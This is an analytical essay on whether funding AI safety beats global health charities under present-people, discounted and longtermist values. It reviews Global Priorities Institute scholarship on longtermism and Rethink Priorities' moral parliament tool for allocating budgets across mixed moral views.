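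The calculation prices the benefit using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a low estimate of about $7 million.

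Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save just over 180,000 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at the low estimate of the value of a life. Shulman and Thornley assume that the costs come at the start and the benefit arrives ten years later, discounted at 7% a year. That reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the costs even if only those people count. With their preferred 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

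Shulman and Thornley accept that longtermists would want more than this. Longtermists would pay for refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, although these would save hardly anyone alive today. They would also fund measures against AI and pandemics that cost too much to pass the test, and would give nuclear war less priority, because Ord puts its existential risk at only 0.1%. Voters would reject the taxes and cuts that a full longtermist policy required. But Shulman and Thornley argue that the remaining difference in existential risk would be small, because the best measures pass the ordinary test and later ones overlap with them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year out of concern for future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

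They don't calculate the size of this difference in risk, and even a small one can matter a lot to a longtermist, for whom 0.001 points can be worth a billion lives. Their argument shows that ordinary values can justify a great deal of catastrophe prevention by a government, but it doesn't show that this amount would satisfy both sides.

The economist Charles Jones asked the same question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He gave future generations no weight and assumed a 1% chance of extinction over about a decade. He also assumed that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, his model gives an optimal budget of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

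The numbers in this March 2025 version are inconsistent. At $85,000 of GDP per person, the budget comes to about $134,000 per person and removes only a third of the 1% risk, yet Jones values removing all of it at $100,000 per person. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of income but the spending in ten-year periods. On his inputs, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000. Even in the uncorrected model, the best budget was zero in a third of his 10 million simulations, mainly where the risk was low or the spending ineffective.

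*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even on the lowest expert estimates of that risk. But that is how much eliminating the risk would be worth, and no funding opportunity offers to eliminate it.

### What a donor gets for $1 billion

A donor learns little from a program passing a government's test, because a government will pay millions of dollars to save one of its own citizens, while a donor can save a child abroad for a few thousand. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a list of global health charities with strong evidence behind them, gives average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for bednets. If Shulman and Thornley's package has a 0.1% chance of preventing five billion deaths,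 it costs $80,000 per life saved. At their preferred 0.5%, it costs $16,000, still about three times as much as bednets. The AI part may be much better value than the rest, but they don't estimate it separately.

Suppose that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people by 0.001 percentage points, the figure that Greaves and MacAskill used. That saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, which is worse value than all four of GiveWell's charities. If the work lowers the chance by 0.01 points, it saves 800,000 lives at $1,250 each, which is better value than all four. It matches a charity that saves a life for $4,500 if $1 billion lowers the chance by about 0.0028 points, or one in 36,000. As with Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the result depends on a factual estimate, and nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much $1 billion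 would lower the risk.

Eli Lifland made a similar comparison in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. He started from a guess by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. If the spending lasts 30 years and the risk starts at Ord's 10%, $3 billion reduces it by 0.1 percentage points. That is $375 per life saved, about a twelfth of the $4,500 he used for GiveWell. He considered the estimates too rough for a gap of that size to show which was more cost-effective.

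Two people close to the largest funder were also unconvinced by the case for AI risk funding that counts only present people. In a reply that Lifland collected, Dustin Moskovitz wrote that an advantage of "4-20X" without counting future people did not seem decisive. Muehlhauser thought AI risk was substantially harder to reduce with the available grants than the 80,000 Hours figure implied. He said that valuing future people might be necessary for AI risk grants to beat bednets, though perhaps not to pass a government's test.

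A funder who gives up longtermism but counts animals could move money from AI safety to animal welfare, even if AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets. Lifland's very rough figure for animal welfare was $450 for the equivalent of one human life, which is cheaper than the optimistic $1,250 for AI. Rethink Priorities has since built more careful cross-cause estimates.

### Which values change the verdict

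The table shows how the cost of saving one present life, or its equivalent, changes with the donor's values.

| Value assumption | $1 billion buys 0.001 points | $1 billion buys 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| Present people only, no discounting | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| 3% discount rate, catastrophe in 10 years | $16,800 | $1,680 |
| 3% discount rate, catastrophe in 50 years | $54,800 | $5,480 |
| One future generation also counts | $4,170 | $417 |
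| 100 trillion future people count | $1 | $0.10 |
| Chances below one in 1,000 count for nothing | No value | No value |

Discounting weakens the case here much less than it weakens the longtermist argument, which fails at a discount rate of 1% a year. At 3%, AI safety still comes out ahead in the optimistic case if the catastrophe is ten years away. If it is fifty years away, AI safety does worse than three of GiveWell's charities and about as well as the fourth. The table also overstates the value of AI safety in the fifty-year case, because many people alive today will have died of other causes by then.

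Counting years of life instead of lives favours global health, because the small children it saves have more years ahead of them than the average person. If the average person has 40 years left, AI work costs about $31 per year of life in the optimistic case and about $313 in the pessimistic case. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets a funding bar for health grants of $100 per year of healthy life, up from about $50. AI work that cost $75 per year of life would have failed the old bar but would pass the new one, with no change in the donor's values or the risk.

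Risk aversion can favor either option, as it can in the longtermist argument. In the optimistic case, there is a 99.99% chance that the $1 billion prevents no catastrophe, while the same money spent at $4,500 per life would almost certainly save about 220,000 people. A donor who values a life saved with near certainty at more than 3.6 times an expected life saved should therefore choose global health, even in the optimistic case. But if she thinks the death of everyone is more than 2.8 times as bad as the same number of separate deaths, she should choose AI safety even in the pessimistic case. One commenter on Lifland's post similarly thought extinction would be "extra bad", though that view may partly reflect concern for the people who would have come later.

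A little concern for future people is enough to change the pessimistic verdict. The table's fourth row uses an assumption from Jones, who adds one future generation the size of today's population and counts each new life as worth two lives that are half over. That triples the benefit and lowers the cost to $4,170. In a reply to Lifland, Benjamin Todd thought that making existential risk the top priority probably meant valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one, which is far less than counting 100 trillion future people.

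To match GiveWell's cost-effectiveness, $1 billion must reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 36,000 if only present people count, but by only 1 in 450 million if 100 trillion people count. The case for a grant depends on longtermism if its effect falls between those two thresholds. A grant with a larger effect is worth funding on either view, and one with a smaller effect on neither. Thorstad's objections reduce the value of a long future, so they would raise the longtermist threshold and narrow the range, without changing the threshold for present people.

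### The missing measurement

The optimistic figure is poorly supported. Lifland's post also cited a proposal for a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01-percentage-point reduction in existential risk, or $125 to $1,250 per life. A commenter pointed out that this was a price someone had suggested paying. It does not show that any grants are available at that price, just as a proposal to fund charities that save a life for $500 would not show that such charities exist.

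More elaborate models also lack a measured value for how much research reduces the risk. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a post by a student, assumes that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5%. The student took that figure from a forum comment and said that nobody had measured it. A forecaster then pointed out that the post had misreported his group's estimate of the risk as 0.75% when it was 25%. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

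Even if someone produces better estimates, they may soon be out of date. Claire Zabel noted in a 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that research areas go in and out of fashion within a few years, and that an election can sharply reduce the value of a group that works with one party. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on studies that took longer than most of AI safety has existed.

Work on AI risk could also do harm, for example by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average benefit is then a fifth of what it would be if the programme were certain to lower the risk. The cost per life saved rises from $1,250 to $6,250, which is more than for any of GiveWell's four top charities.

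Some donors will not fund anything based on numbers like these, however many lives are at stake. A funder who hedges across methods as well as values could therefore move a lot of money out of AI safety, even if the calculations support funding it for the sake of people alive today.

### A lower stopping point and different work

Even if ordinary values justify the first billion dollars spent on existential risk, they may not justify the tenth. Todd guessed that later donations would do 10 to 100 times less good than the first $1 billion. Suppose that the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent, and that at $1 billion, another billion would reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points at the current rate. A donor who counts only present people should then stop once total spending reaches about $3.6 billion, where AI safety becomes no better than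 GiveWell's $4,500 per life. A donor who counts 100 trillion future people should continue until it reaches $45 trillion, so she would run out of money first. Coefficient alone now spends several times the $100 million a year that Shulman and Thornley gave as a ceiling for the whole world, so the case for its next grant depends more on longtermism than the case for its early grants did.

The two views also favour different AI work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who exist now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligent AI could extend this to about 1,400 years by curing ageing. Launching the AI immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40. If the AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

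Delaying advanced AI may be worthwhile if safety research is making progress, but people die in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is a few years at most, and discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens it somewhat. His earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if we count everyone who might ever live. Donors who focus on people alive today and longtermists could both fund technical research that makes AI safer soon, but only longtermists have an obvious reason to fund a campaign for a pause of several decades.

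Bostrom does not endorse the present-people view as a whole. Replying to critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he suggested that the view might be one caucus in a moral parliament. The calculation also depends on valuing each extra year about equally, but most people would refuse a gamble that gave them a one-in-a-million chance of living ten million times as long and otherwise killed them at once.

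Longtermists' priorities have also changed. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that they now pay much more attention to AI risks that would not kill everyone. A bad regime that lasted a million years would be one of the worst possible outcomes for a longtermist, but someone who counts only people alive today would consider just the first few decades of harm and weigh preventing it against other work, such as preventing malaria.

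### What shorter AI timelines change

If AI causes a catastrophe within ten years, nearly everyone it kills is already alive. This makes the longtermist premise less necessary, and *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* says the case for arguing from near-term danger has become more urgent as people's timelines have shortened. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* goes further, arguing that if AI systems replaced humanity and carried on civilisation, the future would still have inhabitants. On this view, the loss would be a disaster for eight billion people but not an astronomical one, so the argument would have to rest on the interests of people alive today.

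Short timelines also reduce the value of donating to global health charities instead. A child whom a donor saves from malaria today might die in an AI catastrophe a few years later, or might have survived anyway because advanced AI had ended malaria. For these reasons, a donation to GiveWell's charities is worth 74% of its face value in the 2026 student model, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400. This change is small compared with a tenfold uncertainty about what AI safety spending achieves. Short timelines may also reduce what research grants achieve before the danger arrives.

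Coefficient Giving drew a different conclusion for its health budget. In July 2026 it raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected more philanthropic money in future. It also cited the rapid advance of AI. If AI may soon make the world much richer, the same amount of health funding does more good now than later. Shorter timelines thus gave Coefficient, the largest AI risk funder, a reason to spend faster on both health and AI risk.

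## Scholarship: the Global Priorities Institute and academic tests of longtermism

In the calculations above, counting 100 trillion future people lowered the cost of saving a life through AI safety work from thousands of dollars to one dollar or less. From 2018 to 2025, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the University of Oxford employed philosophers, economists and psychologists to study such assumptions, a field known as global priorities research. Open Philanthropy gave the institute about $17.6 million. This funding was in principle a hedge, because if the case for longtermism contained a serious mistake, the researchers might find it and Open Philanthropy could then move its money.

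### The institute and its money

The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* says its mission was to address deeply unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood. The institute also wanted other academics to take up these questions. Over seven years it held 20 workshops, ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers and placed its economics trainees in doctoral programmes at universities including MIT and Stanford. Its publication list includes papers in leading philosophy journals and five books, one of which is MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty*.

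The institute's economics research was mostly theoretical at first. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt said she wanted more empirical work. In the early 2010s she had compiled the evidence on popular development programmes such as bednets to see which was best, but the results varied a lot. She reasoned that if effects are that hard to predict in a field as well studied as global development, they must be harder to predict in fields with less evidence.

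GPI also did some AI safety research, including several papers by Elliott Thornley on designing AI agents that people can reliably shut down. Open Philanthropy's grants were for general support and running costs, so they presumably paid for some of this work as well as research on whether such work deserves funding.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Global Priorities Institute*, Open Philanthropy gave a seed grant of £2 million in January 2018, and two private philanthropists committed another £2 million. Open Philanthropy later enlarged the seed grant, which was to pay for three research fellows, two operations staff and a bigger office. Open Philanthropy's database lists six grants to the institute in all.

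| Grant | Amount | Purpose or programme |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3.1 million | Support for effective altruism |
| April 2020 | $3.3 million | General support, reviewed by a committee on effective altruism grants |
| June 2021 | $3.3 million | Growing the community that researches humanity's long-run future |
| August 2022 | $2.3 million | Global catastrophic risks |
| February 2023 | $2.5 million | Global catastrophic risks |
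| October 2023 | $3.1 million | Global catastrophic risks |

The total is about 4% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. The last three grants, worth $7.9 million, came under the same heading as Open Philanthropy's AI safety work, so the money for the research came from the budget that the research was examining. The investigator for the first grant was Nick Beckstead, whose academic work Greaves and MacAskill cite as a precedent for strong longtermism.

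This is an obvious conflict of interest, but GPI still employed critics of longtermism. David Thorstad was a research fellow there from July 2020 to August 2023, according to his CV, and wrote some of the best-known academic criticism of longtermism during that time. His employment is good evidence that the money did not dictate the conclusions, but it doesn't show whether the funder listened to them.

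GPI closed at the end of July 2025. In its history, GPI gives no reason for the closure and names no successor, but it expects a community of interested researchers to pursue many of the same questions. A separate Oxford body, the Future of Humanity Institute, had closed in April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the Faculty of Philosophy had announced it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and that it never made its reasons public.

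### What the case for strong longtermism needs

Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as a claim about the most important decisions people face today. In those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next century or so. To the objection that the effects of any action fade over time, they reply that some states of the world last once the world has entered them, such as extinction and possibly permanent rule by a superintelligent AI. If the world may soon settle into a good lasting state or a bad one, anything that shifts the odds has a lasting effect.

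"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares spending on asteroid detection, pandemic preparedness and AI safety with spending on bednets. On its main estimate of the future population, all three save far more lives per dollar than bednets. On its most cautious estimate, 100 trillion people, only AI safety does. Spending $100 on AI safety would save 100 lives, compared with 0.025 for bednets, 0.02 for pandemic preparedness and 0.00003 for finding the remaining large asteroids. So for a reader who distrusts speculation about space settlement, AI safety is the only one of the three that still beats bednets, and it is also the only one whose figure lacks hard evidence.

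They also want to persuade people who don't think morality is always about producing the best outcome. They argue that when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and nothing seriously wrong is involved, a person ought to choose an option close to the best. Deciding where to donate fits this well, because the donor gives the same amount either way.

Karri Heikkinen's *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge From Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (2022), another GPI working paper, disputes that the argument is so robust. Heikkinen thinks longtermism conflicts so deeply with views that refuse to add up small benefits across people that longtermists would do better to attack those views than to accommodate them. Greaves and MacAskill's reply is that such views would also excuse people from voting, but they concede in a footnote that a voter is not passing up a chance to save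 many identified people. A funder choosing between bednets and AI safety might be passing up such a chance, though a bednet donor usually can't say which children will live because of her, so the concession may not weaken their reply much.

### Persistently high risk

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) grants longtermists their value assumptions and develops his argument that persistently high existential risk weakens the case that reducing it has astronomical value.

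In his simplest model every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to four centuries' worth of value, and at 0.1% to nearly a thousand.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which includes the value of this century and the expected value of all later ones. The gain is the product of the two, f × r × v/r, which equals fv. Halving the risk is therefore worth half the value of one century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century's value. If the value of each century grows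 linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, eliminating this century's risk is worth v/r, or five times the value of the first century when the risk is 20%.

The effect on the case for AI safety can be large. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. With ten billion lives in each century, Thorstad's model gives these results:

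| Risk in every century | Value of surviving this century | Lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 0.05 | 2 times better |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 1 | 40 times better |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 100 | 4,000 times better |

The bottom row is the cautious estimate from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. The values and the grant are the same in every row, yet the advantage over bednets falls from 4,000 to 2.

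A pessimist who puts total risk at 20% could fairly reply that AI may account for half of it. If $1 billion removes 1% of that AI risk, it lowers the total by 0.1 percentage points, a hundred times more than the table assumes, and AI safety is 200 times better than bednets. Thorstad's argument removes the astronomical numbers, but the comparison with bednets still depends on what a grant achieves.

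Longtermists can also recover the large numbers by supposing that the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, only 0.1, because humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of reaching safety. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day, who should spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts a weekend but might as well enjoy the time she has if it lasts a year.

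So a lot depends on why the risk would fall so far and so soon. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this thin on detail, and where he can estimate the effect, it is too small. For example, a world government would have more reason to prevent extinction than a national one, but India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so uniting humanity would multiply their stake by less than seven. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most people who worry about extinction fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it.

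In a footnote, Thorstad defers the argument that matters most to AI funders, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. If that is right, making the first such system safe could secure a very long future, whereas if AI is one danger in a long series, surviving it adds a few centuries at most. A longtermist who accepted Thorstad's model would therefore have a reason to prefer AI safety grants that might lower risk permanently over grants that only help humanity through the next few decades.

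One reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism: A broader critique of Thorstad*, uses Beckstead's remark that we know too little to be nearly sure either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. This uncertainty greatly strengthens the longtermist's case. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 90% chance that risk will stay at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it will be 0.01%. Surviving this century is then worth about 1,000 centuries on average, and on the table's other figures AI safety is 400 times better than bednets. Almost all of that value comes from the low-risk scenario, but a 10% chance is large enough that she can accept the result without relying on tiny probabilities.

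### Errors in the arithmetic

Thorstad (2024) examined the published estimates in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. An earlier version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), contains the calculations.

Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, if Earth can support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the reduction adds one chance in 100 million of surviving the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. Even that slim a chance requires the risk in each century to be below about two in a million, some 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many longtermists fear. People alive today can affect the risk in their own century and perhaps in the next few, but they can do little about the risk hundreds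 of millions of years from now.

Thorstad's other main objection is that estimates of the value of reducing one risk ignore the others. He takes a well-known calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, this costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But the people saved, and their descendants, might die in another catastrophe. If total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health work. He adds in his working paper that standard demographic models give a significant chance of a world population well below one billion, so assuming a steady ten billion for a million years may be generous.

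AI safety estimates need the same corrections, since humanity could survive AI and then die in a pandemic. The corrections would probably reduce these estimates less, because the people who make the estimates usually think AI accounts for much more of the total risk than pandemics do.

### Effects that don't last

The effects of a particular grant may fade even if humanity survives. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) asks whether, as we look further ahead, the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to predictably influence it shrinks. In Philip Tetlock's research on expert political judgement, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, although Tarsney notes that it remained significantly better than chance. Tarsney knows of no data on forecasts more than a century ahead.

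Tarsney concentrates on attempts to move the world into a better state that then persists. For the benefit to last, the worse state would also have to persist without the attempt. If a charity gets a parliament to pass an AI safety law five years earlier than it otherwise would have, the charity's effect lasts five years, however long the law stays in force.

He builds two models. In one, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. In the other, it spreads through space, and the value at stake grows with the cube of time. Suppose each year there is a chance q that some event wipes out the difference a grant made. On Earth, the grant's total effect is proportional to 1/q, so halving q doubles its value. With cubic growth, the total is proportional to 1/q⁴, so halving q multiplies the value by 16. Even a small probability of a stable, space-faring civilisation can therefore account for most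 of the grant's expected value.

He concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities, but that on some plausible views of the facts, its advantage depends heavily on those probabilities.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), also from GPI, defends relying on them. Greaves and MacAskill draw on an argument by Beckstead and the GPI philosopher Teruji Thomas that makes refusing expensive. Begin with a thousand people saved for certain. At each step, multiply the chance of success by 0.99 and make the prize ten times larger. Each step looks like a good trade, but after about 2,750 of them the chance is one in a trillion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble, and whose preferences are consistent, must reject one of the steps along the way. And since the prize could have grown by any multiple, she must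 at some point turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a 1% cut in her chance of getting it. I would not

 call that absurd, but it is a strange place to draw a line.

### Cluelessness

Tarsney assumes that a funder can put a precise number on every probability. He refers readers to Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) for the problem without this assumption. On this approach, a funder has a range of reasonable probabilities, and one option is better than another only if it does better across the whole range. Suppose she thinks AI safety saves between 0.001 and 100 lives per $100. Bednets save 0.025, which is inside that range, so neither option is better than the other. Her values give her no reason to move the money in either direction, even if she is a committed longtermist.

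Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable range goes as low as 0.001, though they are more confident that 0.001 would be an unreasonable best guess. The problem also applies to bednets, because the figure of 0.025 covers only their short-term benefits, and saving a child's life also has effects centuries later that nobody can foresee.

A related worry is that funders may be missing something altogether. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, with no idea how much science would come to matter. They answer that a funder can set aside some probability for everything she hasn't thought of, and must then act on the considerations she has. This is reasonable as a theory of rational choice, but a funder who follows it could still harm people, as the medieval longtermists might have.

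Some donors prefer known odds, which seems to favour bednets. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational, and add that it may not favour bednets anyway. For example, a person might already hold a bet that pays $100 if the next ball drawn from an urn is red, without knowing the proportions of red and black balls in it. A second $100 bet, on black, also has unknown odds, but taking it guarantees her $100. A donor who cares about how the world turns out, rather than about her own record, is in a similar position, because the chance of extinction is already very uncertain and paying to reduce it need not add to that uncertainty.

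Greaves and MacAskill list the cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness and fanaticism as the weakest points in their own case. Their critics at GPI worked on the same three points.

### Influence on arguments and on budgets

The research clearly influenced academic argument. Greaves, Thorstad and the philosopher Jacob Barrett edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a 608-page Oxford University Press volume by both supporters and critics. It includes a chapter in which Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should prevent catastrophes for ordinary reasons. Scholars have not reached a consensus on longtermism. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about whether its minimal or expansive form is more plausible. Schmidt and Barrett argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023) that the standard case may be more robust when applied to institutions than to individuals.

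No effect of GPI's research on a funder's AI safety budget can be documented. Open Philanthropy described the research as meant to inform the decisions of people and institutions trying to do as much good as possible, but its grant pages do not name a decision that the research informed. The pages for the 2023 grants, which came from its global catastrophic risks budget, mention only operational costs.

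The dates also suggest that this scholarship did not have a large effect on funding. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, two years before GPI existed and five years before the 2021 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. That paper draws on Open Philanthropy's work. It cites the funder's spending to show how neglected AI risk was, and it supports its bednet benchmark by citing the funder's struggle to find better short-term options.

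Academic criticism of longtermism has had no more visible effect on funding than academic support. Thorstad's two papers came out in 2023 and 2024, and Coefficient still more than doubled its AI safety commitments between 2024 and 2025. The budget might have grown faster without the criticism, but no public evidence suggests this.

Academic arguments could have influenced grant decisions without leaving a written record, through people like Beckstead, who investigated GPI's first grant and co-wrote a paper on its publication list, and Shulman, who has advised Open Philanthropy. Some influence is therefore plausible, but these connections don't show how much there was, or whether it raised or lowered spending on AI safety.

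In a Manifund funding request, *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad said he wanted to use academic research to change the effective altruism movement, and asked for help with his blog and social media. The costs he listed included $250 a year for web hosting and $100 for Twitter.

Research works as a hedge only if someone who controls the budget is willing to act on it. Open Philanthropy could have said in advance which findings would lead it to spend less on AI safety or choose different AI safety grants, but none of its six grants to GPI came with such a public commitment.

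## Simulations: Rethink Priorities' models of mixed moral views

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on global health, animal welfare and AI, has built several simulations since 2023 that recommend budgets for funders. Anyone can change an assumption and see how the recommended budget changes, whereas a funder who pays for research on longtermism still has to decide what the findings mean for her budget.

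Rethink Priorities (2023) designed the first model, a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Even for fairly simple short-term projects, much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. A project's average value can therefore depend on a few simulated scenarios, and a donor who distrusts those scenarios may rank the projects differently.

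The model was part of the CURVE series, which Rethink Priorities introduces in *Causes and uncertainty*. Its researchers used the series to consider alternatives to maximising expected value, and to ask whether a donor who does maximise it must put existential risk first. One report in *The CURVE Sequence* describes how a contractualist, who thinks actions must be justifiable to each person they affect, might set priorities. She could count the moral claims each dollar addresses, adjusted for their strength.

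Another Rethink Priorities report examined risk aversion. Some donors mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, some want to avoid spending money that does no good or causes harm, and some distrust bets with unknown odds. The report found that campaigns to free hens from cages were cost-effective under nearly every reasonable type and level of risk aversion it considered. The case for AI safety depends more on the type of risk aversion, because the first two attitudes can lead to opposite conclusions about funding it.

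In 2024 a second series, CRAFT, added two tools that anyone can use. Rethink Priorities describes the main uncertainties in the portfolio builder as attitudes to risk and how returns change as a project gets more money. The moral parliament tool adds disagreement about values.

### How the moral parliament tool works

The user first chooses some worldviews. Each worldview has an attitude to risk and a set of weights, where 1 means full importance and 0 means none. The weights cover different creatures, people who don't exist yet, preventing harm as opposed to creating good things, and pleasure, flourishing and justice. The tool's Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to animals, gives weight to justice but not to pleasure or pain, and is highly averse to risk. Its person-affecting consequentialist worldview gives no weight to future people.

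Rethink Priorities invented 19 projects to score under these worldviews. Each project has a profile of who benefits and how. A project against existential risk mostly benefits future people, while a health project mostly benefits people alive now. Each project also has a scale, which is the value it would create if it succeeded and the user cared about everything it did, and probabilities that it will fail, backfire or succeed spectacularly. The tool combines these into a score for each project on each worldview, so even a huge shrimp welfare project scores zero on a worldview that gives shrimp no weight.

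Next, the user gives each worldview seats in proportion to her credence in it. Finally, she picks a procedure, such as "my favourite theory", expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining or a "moral marketplace", in which each worldview spends its proportional share of the budget. She can also have the delegates vote. In ranked-choice voting, they rank the projects and the winner gets the whole budget. In approval voting, they accept any allocation close enough to their ideal.

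### The same seats, different budgets

To model the effective altruism movement as a whole, Rethink Priorities based the parliament's seats partly on the movement's 2019 survey, in which 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. It gave about two thirds of the seats to utilitarians, a quarter of them "negative" utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering but not about creating happiness. The survey did not ask about every worldview in the tool, so the researchers had to guess how to allocate some seats. For example, they gave many to egalitarianism to represent people who focus mainly on animals.

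Nine projects competed for the money, three each from global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The catastrophic risk projects were one on AI, one on pandemics and the Cassandra Fund, an invented campaign that warns the public about existential threats in order to get safety laws passed.

| Procedure | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Mostly catastrophic risks |
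| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | All three areas, with little for standard global health |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread across projects and areas |

AI is one of only two projects funded under expected choiceworthiness, and it gets nothing under ranked-choice voting. The tool assumes diminishing returns, which favors spreading money across projects, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption.

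In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, gave equal credence to every theory in the tool, then to all except Nietzscheanism, then only to the consequentialist ones. He also tried unequal credences. With credences and facts held fixed, changing the procedure could send at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it, to any one of the three cause areas. The problem remained even when he included only consequentialist theories, because they disagree with each other.

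Davis then added a tenth project, which aimed to reduce the worst methods of pest control. In the consequentialist run, this substantially changed the split under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points based on its place in each delegate's ranking. The split changed only slightly under the other procedures. A funder who used the Borda count could therefore move money between AI and other causes just by adding or removing proposals.

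Equal credences are not fully neutral, because a theory would get twice as many seats if the tool listed two versions of it instead of one. Expected choiceworthiness has a worse version of this problem, which Davis illustrates with contractualism. Suppose a donor gives contractualism 10% credence and gives 0.1% to a variant with the same recommendations but stakes 100,000 times higher. The variant then has 1,000 times as much influence as the original.

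Changing a project's assumed scale can matter as much as changing the voting procedure. The Cassandra Fund's initial scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project, but in a parliament with equal seats for every worldview, the fund does badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made its scale ten times larger, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not.

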